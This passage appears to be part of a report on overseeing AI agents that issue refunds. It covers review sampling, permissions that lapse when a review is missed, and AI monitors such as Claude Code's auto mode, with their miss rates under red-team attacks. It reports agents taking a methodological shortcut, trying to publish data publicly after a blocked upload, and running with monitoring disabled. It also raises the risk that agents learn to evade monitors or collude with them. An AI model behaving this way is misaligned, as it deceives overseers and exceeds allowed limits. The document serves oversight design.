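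The reply is sound but incomplete, because an unread log can help recover money only if something else exposes the error while the money is still recoverable. Suppose 95% of suppliers notice a missing payment, but by then the bank can return only 10% of the money. The log could then help recover at most 9.5% of what the office lost. If the card processor would reverse 80% of double refunds, but only 5% ever come to light, the limit is 4%. These percentages are invented, but suppliers do usually notice a missing payment too late to recover most of the money, and most double refunds could be reversed but go unnoticed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, might not be effective for agents. The log is more useful for helping the office find the cause and prevent the next loss.

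One of Passi and Singh's cases shows what reviewers can miss if they don't read an agent's log. A biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Its final figures fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

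The scientists needed a record of the run to discover the shortcut, which supports keeping one. They found it because they reviewed the run even though the result gave them no reason to suspect a problem. If they had planned to read the log only when something went wrong, the agent would have passed. On a different set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

An unread report can also hurt the person who was meant to read it. If the agent pays $600 in wrong refunds, the log will show that the system sent the manager a report every evening. That record may be the company's best evidence that the manager knew about them, even if the company never set aside time for reading the reports.

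## Scheduling, sampling and enforcing review

The agent in the larger office reports 10,000 actions in a five-day week. A reviewer who has to open the bank record needs about two minutes to check one, so checking them all would take 333 hours, or full-time work for more than eight people. The office can realistically check only a sample. It has to decide who will check the sample, how often, and what the agent may still do if nobody checks it.

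### The procedure in order

The office should start by naming a reviewer, and a deputy for holidays and sick leave. A shared mailbox would leave nobody in particular responsible. The reviewer and deputy each need their own login, so the record shows who checked what. They also need the authority to reverse a refund and suspend the agent's permission to issue more.

To find the interval between reviews, the office can rearrange the exposure formula and divide the loss it can tolerate by the expected loss per day. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, the agent loses $400 a day, so an office that can tolerate losing $2,000 can review once a week. But if a bad software update pushes the error rate to 20%, the agent loses $16,000 a day and passes $2,000 within an hour. No practical review schedule would catch that in time, so the gateway has to enforce a limit that tight with a cap. An office that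 could tolerate losing $16,000 in one day should review daily. Whatever the tolerable loss, the interval must also be shorter than the time the card processor allows for reversing a payment.

The office then sets the sample size and sampling method before anyone sees the actions. Reviewers who choose their own items may pick the easy ones, or stop early after a long run of correct refunds. Software that the agent can't influence should draw the sample, and only after the agent has acted.

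For each item, the reviewer records "correct", "wrong" or "can't tell", along with evidence from outside the agent's report, such as the bank's reference number for the failed payment. "Can't tell" needs its own category, because an office that counts doubtful items as correct will underestimate its errors. If a reviewer finds no errors in 299 items but can't decide about ten of them, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to about 3.3%.

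Finally, the office decides in advance what the reviewer does after finding an error. The reviewer reverses the payment, looks for the cause, and searches the whole log for other actions with the same cause. The search matters more than the reversal. At the usual rate, the week's log contains 50 wrong actions, which cost $2,000 in total, and a random sample of 299 contains one or two of them. Correcting only those would recover about $60.

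One or two errors in the sample are therefore normal for this agent. Five or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of weeks, so five is a sensible threshold for holding the agent's refunds until someone finds the cause. A single $3,000 refund that should have been $30 warrants the same hold immediately.

### How many actions to check

Suppose that a share *p* of the logged actions is wrong. The chance that one randomly drawn action is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* actions in a sample are correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that product must be no more than 5%, which gives:

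*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

| Share of actions that are wrong | Actions to check | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 28 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

A small sample can detect a serious fault, but detecting rare errors takes a much larger one. The sample size barely depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample. An office with a million actions would also need to sample 299 to detect a 1% error rate. When the sample is a large part of the log, the formula gives a slightly larger number than necessary. A sample of about 2,590 would be enough to detect an error rate of 0.1% in 10,000 actions.

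Sampling saves much less time in the smaller office, where the agent issues 200 refunds a week. If two of them are wrong, the manager has to check 155 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the errors. That takes more than five hours, compared with less than seven for checking all 200.

The figures in the table hold only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If reviewers notice only half, a 1% error rate looks like 0.5%, and the sample has to grow from 299 to 598. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action instead of two, and misses half the errors as a result, saves no time, because 598 actions at one minute each take the same ten hours as 299 at two minutes. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the sample would have to be 2,202 actions and would take 73 hours at two minutes each.

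Spreading the ten hours over the week is better than reviewing the whole sample on Friday, when a fault that began on Monday morning would already have run all week. Reviewing sixty actions a day takes two hours and gives a 95% chance of detecting a 5% error rate on the day it appears. It would almost certainly reveal a jump to 20%.

### What a clean sample can prove

Even if all 299 actions in the sample are correct, the log may still contain errors. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, it contains 50 wrong actions, and about 22% of samples this size would include none of them. The manager therefore can't conclude that the log is clean, or even that it is 95% certain to be.

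Finding no errors in a sample of 299 is evidence against error rates above 1%, because at those rates a sample of that size would be clean less than 5% of the time. The rate could still be just under 1%, which in this office means almost 100 wrong actions a week, at a cost of nearly $4,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean items are evidence against error rates above about 3 ÷ *n*.

Weekly samples with no errors can be counted together. After ten such weeks, the reviewer has checked 2,990 actions, enough to make an error rate above 0.1% unlikely. This works only if the agent and its tasks have stayed much the same. After a change of model, the count should start again because the earlier samples came from an agent that the office no longer uses.

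### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every action has the same chance of selection. The office doesn't need to predict where the errors are, but the sample can easily miss a fault in a small group of actions. Suppose 100 of the week's 10,000 actions are refunds in foreign currencies, and the agent gets 20 of them wrong because it uses an old exchange rate. Those errors are only 0.2% of the log, so a random sample of 299 actions has about a 45% chance of including at least one.

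A stratified sample divides the log into groups and draws at random from each. Fourteen foreign refunds are enough for a 95% chance of catching the exchange-rate fault, which leaves 285 draws for the other 9,900 actions. The office then has to weight the results by the size of each group. If the reviewer finds one error among the 14 foreign refunds and none elsewhere, the best estimate is about seven wrong actions in the whole log. Without the weighting, one error in 299 draws would give an estimate of 33.

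A risk-weighted sample includes more of the actions that look dangerous, such as large refunds, payments to new customers or actions that a monitor has flagged. If the 300 largest refunds make up 40% of the money paid out, checking them covers far more money than checking 300 at random. But the method depends on the office's judgement of risk. A second $30 refund to a regular customer would score low on all these measures, so a reviewer who read only high-scoring actions would never see one, and the office would not find out that its scoring was wrong. Staff who knew the scoring could also keep fraudulent refunds small enough to avoid review.

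Some of the sample must therefore remain random, so that every action has a chance of being read. The office could spend half of its ten hours on the riskiest actions and half on a random draw. But finding no errors in 150 random actions is evidence only against error rates above about 2%, whereas finding none in 299 is evidence against rates above 1%.

Even a good sample of single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps, like the raw invoice rows that ended up in the auditor's file. For a few sampled items each day, the reviewer should follow the whole task from the original request to the last action. These reviews will take much longer than two minutes.

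### Tying the agent's permissions to the review

A reviewer can ignore a calendar entry for months, so the office may want to make the agent's permissions depend on the review. For example, the agent's permission to issue refunds without asking could last seven days, and the gateway could renew it each time the reviewer finishes the week's sample. If the review is late, the agent has to ask before issuing refunds. People then notice the skipped review because refunds slow down and customers ask about them.

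*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a related design in which an agent loses authority when the evidence that justified it no longer applies, even if the agent hasn't changed. For instance, a trading agent tested in calm markets may have to ask for approval once prices become volatile. In the office, last week's clean sample is still an accurate record after a software update, but it is no longer a good reason to trust the updated agent.

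Shajari's design also covers actions already waiting when the agent's permission changes. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. If the gateway authorises an order under version 41 and the agent's trading limit falls while the order is queued, the version becomes 42 and the gateway rejects the order. An office needs a similar check at the moment of payment. Otherwise the agent could queue 500 refunds just before its permission expired on Friday, and the payment system would send them on Monday. Shajari tested the design only in software scenarios with a simulated broker, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in a business.

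The difficult part is choosing what happens after the deadline. If all 2,000 daily actions go to the manager for approval, reviewing them will take 21 hours a day. A manager who didn't have two hours to review the sample will probably approve everything or have the rule removed. A gentler fallback is to halve the agent's daily limit when the deadline passes, and again each day until someone does the review. This slows refunds but doesn't give the manager more approvals than they can handle.

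A cap on unreviewed actions limits the agent by volume instead of time. Suppose the agent normally takes 2,000 actions a day and must ask before acting once 12,000 have built up since the last review. It would reach the cap after six working days, which gives the reviewer one day's grace if reviews are due every five. If the agent's work triples before Christmas, it reaches the cap in two days, whereas a weekly deadline would let 30,000 actions through. The cap resembles Bahidika's action budget, except that the reviewer has to complete a review to release more actions.

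With sampling, the count of unreviewed actions should return to zero when the reviewer finishes the sample for a batch. If the software subtracted only the 299 actions actually read, 9,701 would remain, and the agent would hit the cap on the second day of the next week. This counter belongs in the payment system, as a monthly refund limit does.

Permissions shouldn't expire without warning. The software could remind the reviewer and the deputy on the day the review is due, notify the reviewer's manager the next morning, and reduce the agent's limits the day after. The notice should reach someone who can give the reviewer more time, since the reviewer may be late simply because they have too much other work. If the accounts manager does the reviewing, the notice could go to the finance director.

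### Sign-offs without reading

A deadline also gives people a reason to click "reviewed" without reading anything. A manager with 60 unread items and customers waiting can solve the immediate problem in a second by doing so. Drug manufacturers, which have to review their production records, have had this trouble for years. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists conduct that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had criticised in a growing number of warning letters since 2014, including signing batch records without reviewing them. Cigna's doctors likewise signed denials after an average of 1.2 seconds. These cases show that people can give compulsory sign-offs without a real review, but not how often this happens.

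A false sign-off is in one respect worse than a missed review, because it renews the agent's permission and hides a gap that an auditor would otherwise see. But without a deadline, the reports may go unread. Whether to set one probably depends on how much work the office demands. A reviewer with two hours set aside can honestly check 60 actions, but nobody can honestly sign for 2,000 a day, and a rule that required it would lead to false signatures. The office should make review of the sample compulsory and keep the rest of the log for searches.

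The software can also make a false sign-off harder. For each refund, it could ask for a fact that the agent's report leaves out, such as the date the bank returned the first payment, and check the answer against the bank's data. The reviewer then has to open the right record, though a bored reviewer may still copy the date and miss the error. Timing also helps a little. A reviewer who gives sixty verdicts in four minutes spends an average of four seconds on each, which is too little time to look anything up. A minimum time per item is less useful, because a reviewer can leave the page open and do something else. Seeded flaws test the reviewer's attention more directly.

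The form should also include a "not done" button. If pressing it alerts the manager and gradually slows refunds, rather than stopping them all at once, a reviewer who has fallen behind has less reason to lie.

### Promotion and automatic demotion

An office can use its review results to move actions between tiers. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent earn autonomy one skill at a time. For each skill, the agent at first only observes. It then writes drafts in isolation, all of which a person reviews, and later produces work that a person approves before it takes effect. In the last stage it acts by itself under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. An office agent could therefore issue refunds by itself while a person still reviewed every payment reminder it drafted.

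Once the drafting stage begins, each promotion depends on how often people had to correct the agent's work over a set number of outputs, which Weber and Taneja call a window. The correction rate must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the office has a validated scoring program, enough of the outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises above a limit or its tasks become too different from those it has handled before. Making promotion harder than demotion makes sense for refunds, because a mistaken promotion loses money until someone notices, while a mistaken demotion delays some payments.

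Under the rule as written, an agent that needed no corrections from the start could never be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An office could fix this by exempting agents already under the ceiling.

A low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring the reviewer's engagement and using occasional seeded checks. A lack of checking can also prevent an agent's demotion. When the agent works alone and nobody reads the log, nobody makes corrections, so a week of unread errors looks the same as a week without errors. The office should calculate the rate only from actions with a recorded verdict, and treat a week without verdicts as missing evidence.

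Nobody has shown that the proposal works in practice. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model answering and another grading. When the system had guidance drawn from an expert's methods and style, the average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 out of 1. The pilot measured answer quality, and no agent in it gained or lost a tier. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests.

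AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* specifies more of the numbers for a similar scheme but also reports no results from use. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100 that combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over a window of its last 50 actions. Every new agent starts on probation, with permission only to read and list records. An agent that scores above 90 can reach the top tier, where it has full access and people audit its work afterwards. To be promoted, an agent must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole window, and that threshold is five points higher than the one for demotion, so that the agent doesn't keep switching between tiers. A safety score below the minimum, or a detected prompt injection, demotes the agent immediately.

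None of AWS's rules for changing tiers requires a person to authorise a promotion. People do affect the score, because the share of proposed actions they reject caps its safety component. If operators reject 30%, that component can't exceed 70. But an operator who approves everything never lowers the score.

Fifty actions are also too few to justify much trust. Even 50 in a row without an error are evidence only against error rates above 5.8%. The larger office's agent completes 50 actions in about twelve minutes, and at a 5.8% error rate it would make 116 errors a day and lose $4,640. An office that wants evidence of an error rate below 1% before it lets an agent issue refunds alone needs to check 299 refunds and find no mistakes. For 0.1%, it needs to check 2,995, which would take the smaller office about 15 weeks even if the manager checked every refund.

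A short window is more useful for demotion. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the next 50 actions will almost certainly include several errors. The trigger still needs to allow for some errors, because the larger office's agent makes about ten on an ordinary day and demoting it after a single error would keep interrupting its work.

### Compulsory log review for cards and medicines

Companies that handle payment cards already have to review their logs on a schedule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually called PCI DSS, sets rules for businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The current version, 4.0.1, requires them to review several kinds of log at least once a day:

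- all security events, such as alerts about suspicious activity
- logs from every system that handles card data
- logs from other critical systems
- logs from servers that perform security functions, such as detecting intruders

Under the guidance, "daily" includes weekends and holidays. For less critical systems, each company sets its own interval and has to justify it in a written risk analysis. Companies must keep the logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months available immediately.

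Since 31 March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for daily log reviews because, according to the guidance, reviewing logs by hand is difficult even for one or two systems. The tools compare new activity with a normal baseline and flag events for closer examination. The standard doesn't require people to read a set share of the log, but companies must address the anomalies that the reviews find.

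Another requirement that took effect on the same date resembles the overdue notice described earlier. If the log review stops working, the company must detect the failure, raise an alert, respond promptly, and document how long the failure lasted and what caused it. An office could apply the same rule to its reviewer by treating a missed review as a system fault and recording its start, end and cause.

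The card rules are designed to find intruders and misuse, which limits what an office can borrow from them. If the agent used its own valid login to pay a customer twice, the security logs would probably look normal. The rules may change. The PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on version 4.0.1 in June and July 2026 to prepare the next version, and its *Request for Comments* specifically invited suggestions about supporting AI.

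In October 2022, New York's attorney general announced a $1.9 million settlement with Zoetop, owner of the fashion sites SHEIN and ROMWE, over its handling of a 2018 data breach. Zoetop's failures included not regularly monitoring or reviewing its audit logs for security incidents, according to *Attorney General James Secures $1.9 Million from E-Commerce SHEIN and ROMWE Owner* (2022). *Here Comes the Fashion Cybersecurity Police*, by the law firm Vinson & Elkins, lists this among the company's breaches of payment card security standards. Zoetop had also stored some card details in plain text and failed to act promptly to protect many affected customers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the penalty was for the logs.

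Drug manufacturers follow a different kind of schedule, tied to steps in production. Their laboratory and factory software keeps audit trails, which record who created, changed or deleted data and when. In its guidance, the FDA advises companies to review each audit trail as often as the regulations require them to review the associated data. Some records require review after each significant manufacturing step, and others before the company releases a batch. Where the regulations give no interval, the company should choose one based on how critical the data are, what other controls exist and how an error could affect the product.

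The guidance is nonbinding, but it explains binding regulations. It recommends that companies ensure "the reliability of the review is proven", which goes further than requiring a signature. It also rules out shared logins for second-person review, since the record must show which individual did it. When review must come before release, a company is under pressure to complete it, because an unreviewed batch has to stay in the warehouse. A refund in the inform tier has already gone out, so the office has to create that pressure itself by restricting the agent's next actions.

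European rules are less specific. Annex 11 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines, as quoted in ECA Academy's *Audit Trail Review required before Each Batch Release*, requires audit trails to be "regularly reviewed" but sets no fixed interval. The European Commission's *Stakeholders consultation EudraLex Volume 4* (2025) presented a draft revision of Annex 11 and a draft of a new annex on AI, which provides for human review when necessary. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that both drafts had attracted many comments.

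The FDA checks whether companies carry out these reviews. Its April warning letter, *Ava Inc. MARCS-CMS 721180* (2026), criticised an Illinois drug maker for having no written procedure for reviewing audit trails before it released batches. Inspectors found that analysts had been running unofficial "trial" tests. In one case, two trial results were outside the permitted range, and the company reported only a later result that passed. Inspectors also found that one instrument's audit trail showed no activity for a week in which the laboratory's records listed tests on it. Anyone comparing the two records could have found the discrepancy without special equipment.

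Ava replied that it had trained its staff and written general procedures on data integrity, including audit-trail review. The FDA found the reply inadequate. It asked for the company's audit-trail review procedures, an independent examination of five years of trial tests, and annual audits by a consultant for at least two years. A company that skips routine reviews may therefore have to do many of them later, when the drugs are already on the market.

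Another warning letter from the same month went to Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Michigan, whose owner had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026), the company failed to review them properly. When inspectors pointed out that it had not validated its manufacturing process before distributing drugs, the owner replied that the agent had never mentioned the requirement. The company had many other problems, including insects and filth in the building, and had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it starts again, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output that it uses to meet the manufacturing rules.

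## Using automated monitors for the first reading

If people check 299 of the larger office's 10,000 weekly actions, more than 9,700 go unread. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check all 10,000 and pick out those a person should examine. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that a monitor can prevent harm by triggering either an automated safeguard or a human review. A blocking monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and stops any that look dangerous. A flagging monitor reads the record afterwards and marks suspicious items for a person to review.

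Blocking monitors work in the escalate tier, where they can replace a person's approval or select which requests need it. The office could have a blocking monitor hold any refund that looks odd until the manager approves it, which moves that refund from the inform tier to the escalate tier. Flagging monitors work in the inform tier, where they read the agent's reports before a person does. They can also read the act tier's log, which might otherwise go unread.

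A blocking monitor has to decide within seconds, using only what has happened so far, while a flagging monitor can wait until evening, when the bank may have returned a payment or a customer may have complained. A flagging monitor's mistakes also do less harm, since a false flag takes two minutes of a reviewer's time while a false block keeps a customer waiting. But a flag comes too late to stop a transfer that the bank won't reverse.

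### How auto mode blocks actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a blocking monitor that Anthropic has described in unusual detail. It lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because developers can restore earlier versions. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

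The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds such instructions.

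When Anthropic gave the classifier the explanations and results as well, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

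An office could copy this design to avoid a problem with human review, which is that a manager usually reads the agent's account of a refund before seeing any evidence. The account can't influence a monitor that never receives it. But the monitor also loses useful information. Auto mode's classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented, and a refund monitor without payment records couldn't check whether the first refund had failed. So the office should supply those records directly from the bank.

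Auto mode has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using passwords or services the user never mentioned, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

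Anthropic uses the term "hard denies" for actions that the classifier should never approve. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own hard denies, and an accounts office would probably start with changes to suppliers' bank details.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. Anthropic describes a session in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

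After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to answer. The limit matters because a block stops only one action, and the agent can keep trying others. Once approval is manual, the protection depends on the person who answers the prompts, although three blocks in a row should at least suggest that something needs a closer look.

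### How much auto mode misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action, erring towards blocking. If the first stage blocks the action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

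The set has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

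Apollo Research then tested auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by adding context. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

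| What the classifier had to catch | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went too far (March) | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside (March) | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before the improvements | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers (August) | 11% |

The 7% is the miss rate on attacks Apollo designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, not on ordinary traffic. Anthropic says these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so they might be harder to catch than everyday errors. However, an everyday error can look like reasonable work, and in March the classifier missed a larger share of the real cases than of the synthetic ones. The 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen, so it may make the new version look slightly better than it is.

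A test result can also reflect the agent more than its monitor. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models, and none succeeded in auto mode. But when it tested Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

### Monitoring after the fact

OpenAI and Anthropic also use models to read records of their internal agents' work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, who draw on both companies' reports, OpenAI's monitor reads each conversation's full history, reportedly within 30 minutes of the conversation ending. If the monitor raises an alert, staff should either quickly dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

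Anthropic's February risk report lists separate monitoring of security and of proposed code changes, in addition to the filtered and summarised flags that reach the company's reviewers.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI monitors everything. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that offline monitoring, its term for reading records afterwards, now covered "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Pistillo and colleagues write that OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

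An action that never reaches the monitor can't produce a flag, so a gap in coverage looks like good behaviour. An office can detect some gaps by comparing counts. If the payment system shows 2,000 refunds and other actions on Tuesday but the monitor read only 1,700, someone needs to find the other 300.

The later steps have had less testing than the monitors. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as a future task.

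### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the larger office buys a monitor that flags 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. The agent makes 50 errors in its 10,000 weekly actions, so the monitor flags 45 errors and about 100 of the 9,950 correct actions. The reviewer therefore gets about 145 flags, of which only 31% are actual errors, and the monitor misses 5 errors.

The general formula uses the error rate *p*, the share of errors caught *c* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

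*share of flags that are real = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)*

The result depends heavily on how many errors there are to find.

| Errors in 10,000 actions | Real flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Errors with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 80 | 96% | 200 |
| 50 | 45 | 100 | 31% | 5 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% | 0 or 1 |

If the agent improves to 5 errors a week, the reviewer still has to check about 100 false alarms. People who find one real error in every 23 flags will probably start dismissing flags without looking, for the same reasons they skim reports. To keep the share of real flags at 31%, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold along with the agent's error rate.

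Even so, the monitor saves a lot of work. At two minutes each, checking 145 flagged actions takes about five hours and finds 45 errors, while checking 145 randomly chosen actions finds fewer than one on average. The number of flags is also useful before anyone reads them. On an ordinary day the monitor flags about 29 actions, but if a software update pushes the error rate to 20%, it flags about 376. The gateway could pause refunds automatically at, say, 100 flags in a day.

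Some blocks and flags are false alarms, so counting them doesn't measure how many harms were prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, none of them dangerous, has about a 10% chance of including a block. Gusto would have to check whether the blocks were justified.

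A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. At auto mode's March rates, the office's monitor would catch 41 or 42 of the 50 errors, miss the other 8 or 9, and raise about 40 false alarms. Checking all the flags would take under three hours. At $40 an error, the three or four extra misses would cost about $140 a week, while the reviewer would save about two hours. The stricter setting is probably worth it for refunds, but not for changes to bank details, where a single miss could cost $20,000.

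### Sampling what the monitor didn't flag

The office also has to check some of the 9,855 actions that the monitor passed, to find out whether it really catches 90% of errors. If the monitor caught 45 errors, the total could have been 50 or 500, and the flagged actions alone can't show which. At the rates above, the passed actions contain only 5 errors, so a reviewer would need to read about 4,400 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one.

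Suppose the bank starts marking delayed payments as "returned". The agent interprets this as a failed refund and pays the customers again, and soon 20% of its actions are wrong. The monitor misinterprets the word in the same way and passes all the wrong actions, so the number of flags stays close to normal while the office loses $16,000 a day. A reviewer who compares 14 unflagged actions with the bank statement has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

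Reviewing the flags takes five hours of the reviewer's ten-hour week, which leaves time to check about 150 unflagged actions. The monitor should not help choose them, because people would then still never see the errors it had misunderstood. If all 150 are correct, the error rate among unflagged actions is probably below 2%. There could still be almost 200 errors among the unflagged actions, so a monitor that caught 45 might be catching as little as 19% of the total. After twenty such weeks without finding an error, the reviewer could be fairly confident that the monitor catches at least 82%.

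Even one error in a sample of 150 implies about 66 among all the unflagged actions, which would put the monitor's catch rate at about 41%. An estimate from a single week is very rough, though.

### Whether a monitor shares the agent's blind spots

A monitor can read the whole log, and auto mode's steady 89% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that monitors, unlike people, don't get worse after the fiftieth refund. Anyone who wants people to do all the reading should compare the monitor with a manager who reads 46 of the day's 2,000 actions, not one who reads them all carefully.

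The main worry is that the monitor may fail on the same actions as the agent, as with the "returned" payments. This risk is highest when both use the same model. Pistillo and colleagues treat shared blind spots as a recognised weakness of AI monitoring. They also warn that a monitor could collude with the agent it oversees, but an office is much more likely to suffer from a shared misreading.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested what happens when a model reviews choices made by another copy of itself. The models had to choose one of seven policies by first protecting one party and then finding the best result for everyone. Qwen3-8B, a small model, got 8 of 96 choices right. When a second copy could replace any choice, it corrected 2 of the 88 wrong choices and replaced 7 of the 8 right ones with wrong ones. A Mistral model corrected 6 of its 92 wrong choices and replaced all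 4 right ones with wrong ones.

This doesn't prove that the models shared a blind spot, because they may just have been bad at the task, whoever had done it first. When Ali had them review correct answers from another source, each model changed 85 of 96 to something worse. They were also far weaker than the models that AI companies use as monitors, and the tasks were artificial. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a second model's opinion must improve on the first.

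Ali's remedy was to limit what the reviewer could change. The reviewer could replace a choice only if it identified a broken rule and a replacement that complied, and ordinary software confirmed both. With this limit, the reviewers spoiled no correct choices and still made most of the repairs to choices that broke a rule. But the limit can also block useful changes. On another task, choosing public projects, the Mistral reviewer improved 84 of 96 choices that were allowed but not the best, and the limit would have prevented all 84 improvements.

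An office could let its monitor hold a refund but not change the amount or the recipient. To flag a double payment, the monitor would have to give the reference numbers of both payments, which software could look up before anyone reviewed the flag. The monitor should also not decide whether a person sees the case. In a later test, Ali gave both models an explicit option to escalate when they couldn't verify a choice, and neither used it in 288 reviews.

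Using a different company's model as the monitor should reduce shared errors, but probably won't eliminate them, since developers train many models on similar text. Ordinary software is better than either model at finding errors that the office can define exactly. For example, a search for two refunds on the same invoice finds every duplicate in the payment system, regardless of how the agent or monitor interpreted the bank's message.

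Training can also weaken a monitor if it rewards the agent for avoiding flags, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding harm. Anthropic therefore modified a classifier it had built for some of its training environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Test results from today's models may not hold for their successors either. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

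### When people oversee summaries

A second worry is that people end up overseeing the monitor's account of the agent instead of the agent itself. Suppose one model flags a transcript, another decides whether the flag deserves attention, and a third summarizes the case for the reviewer. A fourth may combine fifty of these summaries into a page for the department head. Someone can read the whole page and still not know about a case that one of the models dropped.

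The success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose the monitor flags 45 of the week's 50 errors, a filter keeps 90% of those, and the summaries mention the important fact in 90% of the cases that remain. That leaves about 36 errors the reviewer could recognise from the summaries. If the reviewer recognises 80% of them, the office corrects 29 of the 50, or 58%, although every step had a success rate of at least 80%. All these rates except the monitor's are invented. An office that had tested only its monitor would believe it was catching 90% of errors.

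Summaries can also make a case look more settled than it is. The summary "Agent reissued a refund after the bank returned the first payment; low risk" is easier to read than the bank record, but it repeats the agent's mistake about what "returned" means. Although a different model wrote the summary, a reviewer who sees nothing else has no outside evidence, just like a manager who reads only the agent's own report.

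The objection is a reason to let people check the summaries against the original records, but it doesn't justify giving up monitors. Without them, the reviewer would have to find 50 errors among 10,000 actions by reading at random. Each summary should link to the agent's actual tool calls and to the bank record, and the reviewer should open both before recording a verdict. The office should also keep the flags that the filter discards and have someone check a small random sample of them each week.

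Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies report separately how many flags other AI agents resolve without human review. An office would find this number useful too, because "all 145 flags resolved" could mean that the accounts manager looked up 145 payments, or that a second model closed 140 and the manager saw five.

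## Testing whether the review works

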